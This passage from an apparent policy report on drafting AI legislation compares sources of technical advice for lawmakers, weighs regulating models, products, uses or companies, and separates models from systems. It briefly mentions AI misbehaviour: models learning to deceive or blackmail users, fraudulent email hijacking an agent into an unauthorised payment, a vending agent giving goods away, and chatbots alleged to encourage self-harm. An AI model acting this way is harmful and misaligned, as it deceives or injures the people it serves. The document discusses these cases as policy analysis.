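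The bill doesn't specify a budget. The old office's 1995 budget was $22 million, which Transformer calculates is worth about $45 million today. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million. The most recent request, from Takano, was for $6 million. The old office had about 190 jobs when it closed. At the same cost per job, adjusted for inflation, $6 million would pay for roughly 25 people. They could answer many questions about draft bills, but they could not produce the kind of reports the old office did.

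An earlier version of the bill, from 2019, would have let any member request an assessment and made all final reports public, according to *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, a summary by the American Institute of Physics. Letting any member ask would give more members a reason to defend the office. But with 535 members and 25 staff, somebody would have to decide whose requests came first.

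### The audit office's science team and the German parliament's office

Congress already has a partial replacement in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress and has carried out technology assessments since 2002. Its pilot study covered the use of fingerprints and other biometrics at the border. GAO ran the study through its usual audit process, held two meetings with 35 outside experts, and published the report about a year after Congress ordered it.

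In 2019 GAO set up a separate Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has since grown from 49 staff to more than 100. GAO (2019) planned to use different methods for technology assessments than for audits, and to give Congress options to choose from. Its scientists also give what GAO calls "just-in-time" technical help and have reviewed draft legislation. Draft review may be the most useful of these services for someone writing an AI bill, since it can catch a bad definition while the text is still easy to change.

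GAO chooses the staff, and Congress pays for them and makes most of the requests. But an auditor checks whether an agency did what it was supposed to do, whereas an assessor has to look ahead at something that may not exist yet. Senator Daniel Inouye objected in 1995 that GAO consisted of "auditors and accountants, not scientists". The new team partly answers his objection. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute calls it "better than nothing" but not a full substitute for the old office.

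The team is also exposed to fights over GAO's other work. CSRL's *OTA*, a page from an advocacy group that wants the old office back, reports that a House committee approved a 49% cut to GAO's funding in June 2025. The vote did not set the final budget, but it shows how legislators angry with GAO's auditors could cut funding for its scientists too.

A 2019 review that Congress ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration recommended building on existing agencies, with GAO doing the in-depth studies and the Congressional Research Service giving more quick advice. A small new office would help committees recruit science advisers and use the material they receive. Committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015, leaving fewer people to read what experts wrote. AIP reports that congressional staff also told the reviewers they would like a "standing roster of experts" to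 call, instead of relying on each office's own contacts. A roster costs very little, and it may be more useful than a long report to an aide with one question about checkpoints.

Germany kept its parliamentary office, which a research institute in Karlsruhe has run under contract since 1990. The parliament's research committee decides on the studies. About six months after ChatGPT came out, the office published a study of generative AI, one of the first by any parliament. An existing office can start work at once, while Congress would first have to find money, a director and a building. Publishing quickly doesn't show that the study improved any German law, and six months is still a long time in AI. Larkmoor released Lark Chat less than six months after training began.

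### A scientist in a senator's office

A fellowship puts a scientist inside the office that is writing the bill. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2026) describes one such fellowship. Kiri Wagstaff has a doctorate in computer science and spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration. In 2023 she joined a group of six AI fellows chosen by the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A panel interviewed her on 15 August and offered her the post on 18 August, and on 30 August she flew to Washington to work for Senator Mark Kelly. The process took about two weeks, which is less time than it would take to open a new agency.

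She analysed proposed bills on AI, aviation and commercial space for technical problems. She met companies, constituents and federal agencies to hear what they wanted, trained Kelly's staff to use AI, and looked for senators in both parties who might work together.

She also helped to write a bill from the beginning. She listed ideas for AI legislation, Kelly told her which he preferred, and she developed those with colleagues. One became the Consumers LEARN AI Act, which would have the Secretary of Commerce draw up a national strategy and run a public campaign on what AI can and can't do. Kelly and a Republican, Mike Rounds, introduced it on 30 July 2024, eleven months after she arrived. A House version followed in September. Sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025, combined with another on AI education, but Wagstaff's February 2026 list of enacted AI measures did not include it.

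Her experience shows that one person can do a lot in a year, though little of it may end up in law. An education campaign is also far less contentious than a duty on frontier developers. The most valuable part of a fellow's work may go unrecorded, because a fellow who spots a bad definition in a colleague's draft can get it fixed before anyone outside sees it.

The arrangement has practical weaknesses. When a fellow leaves after a year, the office loses their knowledge, perhaps halfway through a bill. There are also too few fellows, with Wagstaff counting 36 from her programme for about 90 openings, so more than half the offices that want one go without. And no panel reviews a single scientist's advice. A specialist in Mars rovers may know a great deal about machine learning but rather less about how a company deploys an agent.

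A more political objection is that outside organisations fund many of these fellowships, and some of the money comes from the technology industry. Fellows may also have worked for the companies that a bill would regulate, or hope to work for them later. Of the six in Wagstaff's group, one had worked at Google and another at both Microsoft and Meta. A funder can have influence without giving fellows instructions, by choosing people who already share its views. Those people will sincerely describe some risks as serious and others as far-fetched.

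Kosar thinks the fellowships do more good than harm, especially if they persuade technically skilled people to stay in government. The senator still decides what goes into the bill, and a company's former engineer may know which loophole the company would use. These are fair replies, but the risk of bias remains, though it is smaller when the office knows who pays the fellow and someone with different ties checks the fellow's advice.

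Kosar would prefer Congress to hire such people itself. Irwin (2026), in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer*, reports that Moran, a Texas Republican, is recruiting an AI fellow for his personal staff, apparently the first person in any House member's own office to work only on AI. This removes the outside funder but doesn't give Moran the means to match an AI company's salaries, a problem that regulators share.

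### California's working group

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting mainly that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

The same month, Newsom asked three scholars to advise the state: Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Researchers from their institutions wrote much of the report. The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments from experts and others, and finished in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) has 23 authors and names 24 reviewers of the draft.

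The report sets out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and takes no position on any bill. Its main practical advice is that developers publish more about their models, that outsiders be able to test them without legal risk, that the law protect whistleblowers, and that the state collect reports of harm. It also advises lawmakers to choose thresholds that serve a clear goal and to keep a way to change them.

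Wiener's next bill, SB 53, aimed to turn this into law, and Newsom signed it in September 2025. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, with heavier duties for the largest companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) lists the final version's provisions and those removed from earlier versions.

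| Working group's advice | What reached SB 53 | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Publish safety information | Large developers publish a safety framework, and all covered developers publish a report on each new model they deploy | Any set standard for the content; public disclosure of risk assessments for internal use, which go to the state in confidence |
| Independent evaluation | Large developers disclose how they use outside evaluators | Compulsory audits from 2030; legal protection for outside testers |
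| Protection for whistleblowers | Cover for employees who handle safety risks | Cover for contractors |
| Reporting of harm | Serious incidents go to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and dangers to life go to an authority within 24 hours | Some kinds of incident that cause no actual harm |
| Thresholds that can change | A state department recommends new definitions every year from 2027 | The Attorney General's power to adjust who is covered |

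The committee says the bill's supporters narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", so most of the cuts had little to do with science. The maximum fine also fell from $10 million to $1 million. Business groups such as the Chamber of Progress still opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The loss of the Attorney General's power matters most to a drafter because, if 10²⁶ FLOP turns out to be the wrong threshold, a department can now say so every year, but only the legislature can change it.

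It is hard to say how much the scholars shaped SB 53. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protections, safety incident reporting and outside audits, so the working group did not invent these ideas. It probably made a narrower version acceptable to the governor who had vetoed SB 1047, which is a real achievement but different from improving the bill's text.

SB 53 still has a basic technical flaw. It defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "machine-based system", which confuses models with systems, a distinction to which Sun and colleagues devoted a whole paper. Several leading computer scientists had worked on the report or reviewed it, and any of them could have spotted this quickly. But the state had asked them for principles, and the report left the wording of bills to others. A legislature that appoints a commission should therefore ask some of the commission's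 members to read the draft bill.

The other weak point is that the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 appointed the advisers on its successor. His appointees were distinguished and consulted widely, but another governor could use the same procedure to delay a bill for nine months or to get a report with the conclusions he wanted.

### Asking the public precise questions

Many people who could correct a bad definition will never join a commission or a senator's staff. *The Future of Constituent Engagement with Congress*, Beth Noveck's testimony to a House subcommittee in December 2025, proposes a way to reach them. Noveck is New Jersey's chief AI strategist and earlier founded Peer-to-Patent, a project for the US patent office.

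A patent examiner has to decide whether an invention is new, which means searching for earlier inventions and publications, known as prior art. Examiners are overloaded and can't know every field. Peer-to-Patent showed applications to the public and asked for prior art that the examiner should consider. Contributors had to attach evidence to a particular claim in the application, rather than say whether they liked the patent. Noveck reports that this produced useful evidence with very little spam, and the project spread to Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

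Noveck wants Congress to try the same thing with a single bill or even one subsection. A committee would post the text for a limited time and ask where the language is unclear, what effects to expect, what evidence supports a suggestion and what wording would be better. AI tools would remove duplicates and group the answers by provision, and staff would read the results. She thinks a similar trial, in which the public suggests questions for hearing witnesses, could start within weeks at little or no cost.

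A committee working on a bill that requires a safety report before release might ask, "Can you name a use of a model that this wording would miss?" An engineer at a company such as Larkmoor could point out the gaps in two sentences, but might write pages without mentioning the wording if asked only for an opinion on AI regulation.

Noveck acknowledges that open invitations can go badly. A US presidential transition team once asked the public for ideas and received 44,000, but had no way to find the good ones. Madrid's online platform collected more than 28,000 proposals in seven years, and the city enacted one. The UK Cabinet Office estimates that 25 analysts need three months to process 30,000 responses to a consultation.

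Her favourable evidence comes largely from a project she built herself, and patents are an easier case than bills because an examiner can check whether prior art exists. A claim that a definition would "cripple innovation" is much harder to check. Companies also have lawyers with time to answer every question, and anyone can use AI to submit thousands of plausible comments with little effort. Removing duplicates will not catch comments that a model has worded differently each time. Staff should probably ask for something they can verify, such as a real product that the definition would misclassify, and ask respondents who employs them.

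Direct invitations help reach the right people when they would otherwise never hear about a request for input. When a hearing concerns their subject, Brazil's Senate notifies teachers, scientists and others who have taken part before, which increases participation three- or fourfold. In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists recruited more than 600 volunteer scientists, who contributed to over 40 congressional hearings. A committee could send a clause on model checkpoints to a similar list before publishing anything.

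### Choosing between them

A drafter can combine these sources of advice. A fellow can help with the first version within days, GAO's scientists can review it, and responses to a public request can point out products that neither of them had thought of. Long studies and commissions are better suited to questions that come before drafting, such as which risks are serious enough to need a law.

| Arrangement | Speed | Depth | Independence | Cost |
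|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (1972–1995) | 18 months or more for a full report, briefings sooner | High | Strong once established, though some Republicans disagreed | $22 million a year, about $45 million today |
| Proposed Congressional Office of Technology | Two weeks for a question | Limited in quick answers | Untested; some staff may be on leave from industry | $6 million at the last request, perhaps $100 million for a full equivalent |
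| GAO science team | Quick help on request, about a year for its pilot study | Medium to high | Strong, but Congress can cut its budget | Pay for over 100 staff |
| German parliament's office | About six months for its generative AI study | Medium to high | Outside institute under contract to parliament | Parliament pays |
| Fellow in a member's office | Days, once in post | One person's knowledge | Varies with the funder and the fellow's career | Little to Congress if outsiders pay |
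| California working group | Nine months | High on principles, none on the bill's wording | Academic, but the governor chose the leaders | Mostly scholars' time |
| Structured public request | Weeks | Narrow, sometimes expert | Mixed, since companies can answer too | Little, by Noveck's estimate |

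## Choosing what a law should apply to: the model, the product, its use or the company

Legislators drafting an AI law must first decide what its duties apply to. In Larkmoor's case, the duties could apply to the L-3 model, the products Lark Chat and Lark Desk, a particular use of those products, such as screening job applicants, or the company itself. Each option gives a regulator different things to inspect and leaves different risks uncovered. A law can also combine these options, as the EU's AI Act does.

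### Rules for a model

A rule for models applies to any model with a certain technical property, usually the amount of computation used to train it. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to submit plans for testing and limiting the risk of "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. A regulator can check the amount of computation against the developer's records and read the developer's test results. The developer can reduce the risk by changing what the model learns.

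The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, argues that regulating by use made sense when each AI system did one job, but that general-purpose models have too many uses for this to work. It wants a central regulator whose requirements increase with a model's capabilities. Starting with the model also has a practical advantage, because one repair can protect many people. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that a weakness in a model can pass to every application that runs on it.

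Regulating models is difficult because the same model may write children's stories, draft contracts and screen job applicants. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, observe that these uses have little in common except technical properties such as the model's size, which are a poor guide to any particular harm. A developer may also have many models that are nearly the same. Larkmoor's June and November checkpoints differ by less than 1% of their training, so a full set of paperwork for each would be mostly the same. For this reason, *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models.

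### Rules for a product

A regulator can buy a product and try it like any other customer. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), EU law also allows authorities to acquire samples, take them apart and order a recall. The AI Act applies many of its duties to "high-risk" systems, which it identifies partly by their intended use in areas such as education and the courts. It therefore mixes rules for products with rules for uses. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

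The company that assembles a product writes the system prompt, chooses the filters and decides which tools an agent can use, so it can remove many dangers without changing the model's weights. But a product rule misses anything that happens before the product exists, including the seven weeks in which Larkmoor's engineers used L-3 internally. It can also miss what customers add afterwards. An article in Fortune (2026) asks how anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool that didn't exist when the regulator certified it, and proposes continuous evaluation instead. In *AI Is Not A Product*, Leicht rejects the product view of frontier AI because it judges AI by its outputs. He would aim policy at the companies that build models and at whoever controls the data and computing power.

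### Rules for a use

A rule about use applies to AI in an activity such as hiring, lending or medical diagnosis. The employer, lender or hospital decides whether to rely on the software and can have a person check its decisions. Regulators can look at results, such as a diagnostic tool's error rate, and many already oversee these fields.

Technology investors and companies often favour regulating how AI is used rather than how it is developed. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault (2025) compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes people who attack others with hammers, but it has no special rules for making hammers. He adds that governments did not regulate the basic protocols of email and the web, but held people accountable for what they did with them. In his view, laws on fraud and civil rights already cover most harmful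 uses of AI, although prosecutors may need technical training to enforce them. He also argues that rules on development would mainly hurt startups, which can't assign dozens of lawyers to compliance as large companies can. Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), likewise warned that if creators of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses could afford to create them.

Perault's employer invests in startups that would benefit from this policy, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. His comparison works for fraud, where a person decides to commit the crime, but less well for an agent. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user sets an agent's goal but the agent selects the means, which the user may neither want nor expect.

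Wang and colleagues make a more careful case for regulating uses and consequences. Companies can often avoid a technical definition and still produce the effect that worried legislators. For example, EU law on genetically modified crops targets plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be just as risky. A rule about consequences is harder to avoid this way. It also covers small models, which can do as much harm as large ones in a sensitive setting, according to an article in Tech Policy Press.

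Even these advocates make exceptions, which bring the two camps closer on frontier models. Wang and colleagues would accept a technical trigger if a rule about consequences is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the costs. They think catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons may qualify. Liz O'Bagy of TechNet, a technology industry group, also wants Congress to focus on uses, but in *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* (Washington Examiner, 2026) she calls for stronger expectations on testing and security for the most advanced models.

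### Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating large developers

A company rule covers a developer's conduct as a whole. The best-known proposal is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), by Dean Ball, who co-wrote it before he joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale. Their sample text covers anyone who spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They offer the figure only as an illustration and take no position on how strict the duties should be. The duties could range from publishing information to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face.

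They criticize model rules partly because they think training computation has become a worse guide to ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, could beat many frontier models at coding, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. They also argue that some dangers don't lie in any single model. A spy might steal a secret method that makes training far more effective, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Dozens of small models might work together as one powerful agent. A capable model that lacks information about dangerous pathogens might work with a weaker one that has it. An inspector who examined each model separately could miss all of these dangers.

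Ball and Ramakrishnan criticise use rules for putting duties on people who can't carry them out. If a model learns during training to deceive people, its users will probably not notice, and it makes little sense to ask users to prevent an AI system from blackmailing them. Use rules can also be burdensome. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI decisions that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans and other services. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it could have covered an employer who posted a job advert on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advert. Their example is a small business, which by their own account the bill appears to have exempted, but it could still have covered larger employers who did the same.

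Their alternative is to supervise the developer, as regulators already do with banks, because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after shipping it. A frontier developer is more like a bank, since it can keep changing its product after release. Larkmoor rewrote Lark Chat's system prompt in July and replaced its weights in November, and either change could have made the product less safe.

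With a company rule, the regulator also would not have to decide whether the November weights are a new model. Larkmoor would report regularly on new capabilities and dangerous tendencies in anything it trains, stores or deploys, and would report major decisions between those reports. The regulator could look at internal use, security and the company's accounts as well as its models. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in model design.

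This is a real advantage, but definitions are still a problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample text counts only spending on models meant to reason about as well as a typical person or better, so somebody still has to decide which projects qualify. "Major decision" is also vague. California's SB 53 partly takes this approach, putting company-wide duties on developers but identifying them by the computation used to train their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan say this kind of mixture could be a sensible intermediate step.

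### What a rule for large developers misses

Gardhouse and colleagues object that laws aimed at large developers, including California's and New York's laws, may miss small firms with highly capable agents. A small firm may start from a model that someone else paid to train, or find a cheaper method. If only the largest companies have legal duties, risky work may also move to less careful companies.

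Ball and Ramakrishnan want a high threshold partly to protect startups and partly because regulators have little time and expertise to spare. They are less worried that a large company would split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below it, because courts and banking regulators can already treat related firms as one. But they concede that a rule for large developers may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models far behind the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. Their proposal works best while the most dangerous models are also the most expensive to develop.

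A company rule can require developers of open-weight models to run tests before they publish the weights for anyone to download, but afterwards they can't monitor every copy, recall them all or stop people from removing the safeguards. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models* argues that developers should answer only for known harms "native to the model", and that other rules should apply to the systems that deploy it. This division is reasonable when the deployer is a known business, but it offers little protection against an anonymous user abroad. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention limits on possessing powerful models, but fear the harm to personal liberty. They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

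Deployers also create risks. If the accountancy firm that bought Lark Desk lets it make payments without approval, the firm creates a risk that Larkmoor may not know about. The firm spends nothing on AI research, so a rule that starts at $1 billion of such spending would not apply to it. A legislature that regulates large developers still needs rules for deployers.

### Agents and the problem of many hands

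*Regulating AI Agents* extends this point to any law built around technical objects. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act treats models and systems as having stable risks and identifiable owners. But an agent's risks also depend on its surroundings, tools and permissions, and a deployer can change these long after release without triggering heavier duties.

In one experiment, Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine in the company's office. It sold metal cubes below cost and lost money. A later version, with better models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better there. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two offices are a small sample, but they show that regulators can learn little from a good result in one workplace about how a system will perform in another.

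Responsibility is also spread across many actors. A customer may never hear about weaknesses the developer has found in the model, and the developer doesn't know how each customer will use it. Reed and colleagues note that some risks appear only when parts from several companies interact, so nobody knows about them beforehand. The maker of a payment tool that Lark Desk uses may be neither a model provider nor a system provider under the AI Act, which relies mainly on contracts to cover such suppliers.

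Gardhouse and colleagues suggest paying more attention to agents' tools and permissions and making more use of contract, tort and financial law, but they leave the details to future work. Their paper is therefore more useful for understanding what the AI Act misses than for drafting replacement text. Drafters can still learn from it that a firm with a duty to supervise an agent needs timely information from its suppliers and a technical means of stopping the agent.

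### Three harms compared

The best target depends on the harm. The table shows what each kind of rule could do about three of them.

| Target | Help with a biological weapon | Chatbot that harms a teenager | Agent that makes an unauthorised payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Reaches it early: test for dangerous knowledge and limit it | Reaches part: test whether the model encourages self-harm | Reaches part: test whether text in an email can hijack the model |
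| Product | Reaches part: filter requests and vet customers, unless the weights are public | Reaches it: age-appropriate design, content filters, break reminders | Reaches it: ask for approval before paying and keep a log |
| Use | Reaches it late: punish the attacker | Reaches part: ban AI therapy, which may not cover ordinary chat | Reaches it: the deployer limits spending and answers for errors |
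| Company | Reaches large developers: secure the weights and report dangers | Reaches large developers: report known harms, but small chatbot makers escape | Reaches part: tell customers about known weaknesses |

Punishment after a biological attack comes too late, so the law has to act earlier. Wang and colleagues trace a chain from a harmful intention to an idea, to data such as a pathogen's genome, to a living organism that someone must grow, test and spread. AI may speed up the early steps, but the later ones still need materials and laboratories. Requiring suppliers to screen orders would therefore help even if the attacker used an open-weight model, though AI might also find a way to make the weapon from materials that nobody controls. This harm justifies regulating models and their developers, with supplier checks as another barrier.

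The teenager's case depends more on the product. Curl and Rozenshtein describe two lawsuits, one by a mother who alleges that design defects in Character.AI's chatbot contributed to her son's suicide, and one by parents who allege that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" for their 16-year-old. The allegations point to choices that a chatbot's provider can change, such as content filters, parental consent and limits on long sessions. Post-training matters too, as OpenAI's flattering update showed, so a provider that buys its model from another developer needs that developer's test results.

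Suppose a fraudulent email tricks Lark Desk into paying a false invoice. The accountancy firm could have set a spending limit, and Larkmoor could have made the product ask for approval by default, which might have prevented the loss. A template statute from the UN's trade law commission, which Reed and colleagues cite, makes the user of an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The fraudster would know this, so could not hold the firm to the deal. California's AB 316 prevents defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. Both rules help decide who bears the loss after such a payment.

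### Start from the harm and find who controls its cause

A drafter can begin by describing one harm in a sentence and tracing the decisions that led to it. The duty should normally go to whoever could have made a safer decision at the lowest cost, whom tort lawyers call the *least-cost avoider*. dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* gives a rough division. Whoever trains and releases a model answers for those choices, whoever builds a product on it answers for what the product is allowed to do and where it runs, and a user answers for misusing it on purpose.

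People will disagree about who could most easily have prevented a harm. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of false medical advice, which the developer, the deployer, the platform that spread it or the reader who trusted it might each have stopped. When several parties control part of the cause, each should have a duty for its own part. A party may not know about a danger it has to manage, so anyone who does know should have to disclose it. In the payment case, the accountancy firm would have to limit what Lark Desk can spend, and Larkmoor would have to build in the approval step and warn the firm that an email can hijack the agent.

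## Separating a model from the system built around it

Suppose a small company builds a homework tutor on L-3. It pays Larkmoor to run the June checkpoint and adds its own system prompt, chat window and library of textbooks. If the tutor gives a child dangerous advice, the cause might be Larkmoor's training or something the small company added. A law that gives some duties to the developer of the weights and others to whoever built the service needs to distinguish the model from the service built on it.

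The EU's AI Act needs a clear line between models and systems because Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models and Article 16 to providers of high-risk systems. If the line is unclear, Sun and colleagues expect some duties to fall on companies that can't carry them out. They also expect companies to duplicate each other's work, or each to assume that the other is responsible.

### A test based on trained parameters

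Sun and colleagues looked for an accepted definition before writing their own. They found 896 papers in academic databases and kept 37 after screening. Those papers and the official documents the team reviewed contained 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but only 43 of AI models and related terms, and many of those 43 described a model only as part of a system. The academic search covered only papers in English, so the results mostly reflect debates in Europe and other rich countries.

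They then wrote a conceptual and an operational definition of each term. The conceptual definition of a model calls it the "reasoning or knowledge core" of a system, which is too vague for an inspector who has to decide whether a filter belongs to the core. The operational definition, meant for such decisions, limits the model to its trained parameters (weights) and their architecture. A system is then one or more models, an interface that takes input from an environment and delivers output to it, and the configuration that connects these to any other parts. An agent, with its tools and memory, is therefore a system.

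Sun and colleagues count something as part of the model only if it is a component of the system and consists of trained parameters. They also include the architecture, although training doesn't change it, because the weights can't produce anything without instructions for combining them.

In the table, an *adapter* is a small set of extra weights that a company trains and attaches to a model without changing its original weights. A *retrieval database* holds documents that the software searches while answering, so it can paste relevant passages into the model's input. The *temperature* setting controls how much chance affects the choice of each token.

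| Part | Example | Component of the system? | Trained parameters? | Part of the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The June checkpoint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adapter | Extra weights trained on school essays | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Lark Chat's two pages of instructions | Yes, if stored with the product | No | No |
| Retrieval database | The tutor's library of textbooks | Yes, if built into the product | No | No |
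| Temperature | A low setting for steadier answers | No, it is a setting | No | No |
| Rule-based filter | A list of blocked words | Yes | No | No |
| Trained filter | A small network that detects requests about weapons | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Under this test, rewriting Larkmoor's system prompt on 20 July changed the system, while replacing the weights on 9 November changed the model. A dispute over the use of a textbook concerns the model if Larkmoor trains L-3 on the book, but the system if the tutor only looks things up in it.

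A regulator can apply the test by inspecting files and training records, without judging how intelligent or dangerous a part is. This makes the test practical but unable to measure risk. A few lines in a system prompt may change a product's behaviour more than an adapter does. If the tutor's maker trains an adapter on school essays, it changes the model without altering Larkmoor's files. Whether the law treats the result as a new model is a separate question.

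### Trained filters and other hard cases

Sun and colleagues classify trained filters inconsistently. In their table of components, they count filters as part of the model "in some cases", but when they discuss the AI Act, they treat output filters as parts of the system. This could matter to a customer who switches off a filter that came with L-3. If the filter is part of the model, the customer has modified the model and may take on a developer's duties.

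In a mixture-of-experts model, different groups of weights handle different tokens. Sun and colleagues count all the groups as a single model because they produce one output together and nobody designed them to work separately. A trained filter usually can work separately, since it takes in a request and decides whether to block it. Their reasoning therefore suggests treating the filter as a second, smaller model inside the same system. A law with a high computation threshold would not put a frontier developer's duties on someone who made only the filter.

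Retrieval is a similar case. Sun and colleagues say that a retrieval component doesn't count as a model because it only fetches data. The database isn't a model, but many retrieval tools use a trained neural network to find relevant passages, and that network is a model under their own test. They leave open whether the tools an agent can use belong to the system. They also limit the operational definition to neural networks. They expect their framework to work for at least five to ten years but warn that a fundamental change in AI could require new definitions, so a legislature should be able to revise the definitions it adopts.

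### How the OECD's definition drifted

The confusion in the OECD's definitions spread into other standards and the AI Act, though the definitions drew on a sound source. In 2019 the OECD's expert group based its account of AI on *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. In the textbook, an agent has a function that turns what it perceives into actions. Some agents also have a model, which is their knowledge of how the world works. The model might predict that food in a closed fridge is going bad, but another part of the agent decides what to do about it.

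The OECD group kept this division, calling the two parts the "model" and the "operational logic", though hardly anyone else uses the second term. The division suited older designs better than it suits language models, which engineers call models even though they produce the answer themselves. Under the 2019 scheme, L-3 serves as the operational logic.

The OECD's 2019 definition of a system also had problems. It required sensors, operational logic and actuators, which are the parts that act on the world. A program that calculates credit scores has no actuator of its own, so it counted as a system only because the OECD allowed the bank employee who approves the loan to count as its actuator.

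In 2022 the OECD simplified its diagram and relabelled operational logic as "AI model". It also began to describe a model as interacting with its environment, although in its own example of a self-driving car, the vehicle does the acting. By 2024 the OECD had to account for systems that learn by trial and error without building any picture of the world, so it extended "AI model" to include the part of those systems that chooses actions. The textbook and the 2019 group had each given that part a separate name.

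Each revision had a reasonable purpose, and its drafters had expert work to draw on. The OECD acknowledged in 2024 that people interpret the word "model" differently. But its framework was voluntary, so it did not have to settle on one meaning.

This history suggests that, even with experts involved, somebody has to check every revision of a definition against a list of real parts, such as prompts and filters, to make sure each one still falls on the intended side of the boundary between model and system. Sun and colleagues reached this conclusion from published texts, which can't show what the OECD's experts said in private or whether anyone objected. Sun and colleagues were themselves inconsistent about filters in a paper devoted to this boundary, which supports the same point.

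### What Recital 97 settles

The EU AI Act's *Recital 97* calls for a definition of general-purpose models that is clearly "set apart from the notion of AI systems to enable legal certainty". Under the recital, a model is an essential component of a system but becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Recitals explain a law's purpose but don't create duties of their own.

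The recital agrees with Sun and colleagues' definitions. The June checkpoint is a model, and Lark Chat is a system because it has a chat window. But the recital doesn't help classify an adapter or a trained filter, because it gives an example of what a developer must add to a model without listing what the model already includes.

The EU AI Act never defines "AI model." Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as "an AI model" that can perform a wide range of tasks, and *Recital 100*, which deals with general-purpose models inside larger systems, relies on that definition. JD Supra's *Zooming in on AI*, a legal commentary, points out that readers can only infer a rough meaning from Recital 97, which is not binding. The Commission could fix this without amending the Act by issuing new guidelines, as Sun and colleagues recommend, but courts would not have to follow the guidelines.

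### Italy's order against ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT. It objected, among other things, that OpenAI lacked a proper legal basis for collecting the personal data it had used in training. The service returned the following month after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data.

Sun and colleagues see a mismatch between the problem and the remedy. The authority had restricted a service, but some of its concerns were about training that had already shaped the weights of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI didn't say publicly whether it had removed or isolated the personal data from past training. A company can quickly delete a stored conversation but may have to retrain a model to remove what the model learned from someone's data.

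OpenAI controlled both the model and the service, so the authority was at least dealing with the right company. If an Italian firm had built the chatbot on OpenAI's model, the authority could have ordered it to change its privacy notice or shut down, but the firm could not have changed the training. A drafter who wants to give people rights over training data therefore has to put the duty on the model's developer and decide what happens if removing the data isn't feasible, which Sun and colleagues' definitions don't address.

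### Clearview's algorithm and its database

Clearview AI is an American company that identifies people from photographs. By 2024 it had collected more than 50 billion facial images from websites. Its software turns each face into a list of numbers, which Clearview stores in a database. When a customer uploads a photograph, the software converts that face the same way and looks for the closest match.

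Clearview argued that its algorithm was a neutral tool, separate from the data. A 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, similarly separated the algorithm from the database. It barred Clearview from giving most private organisations in the United States access to the database and, for five years, from giving access to anyone in Illinois. The company could still sell the algorithm without the database. Regulators in the EU, Canada and Australia objected to the whole process, from collecting the photographs to storing the lists, which they treated as biometric data about identifiable people.

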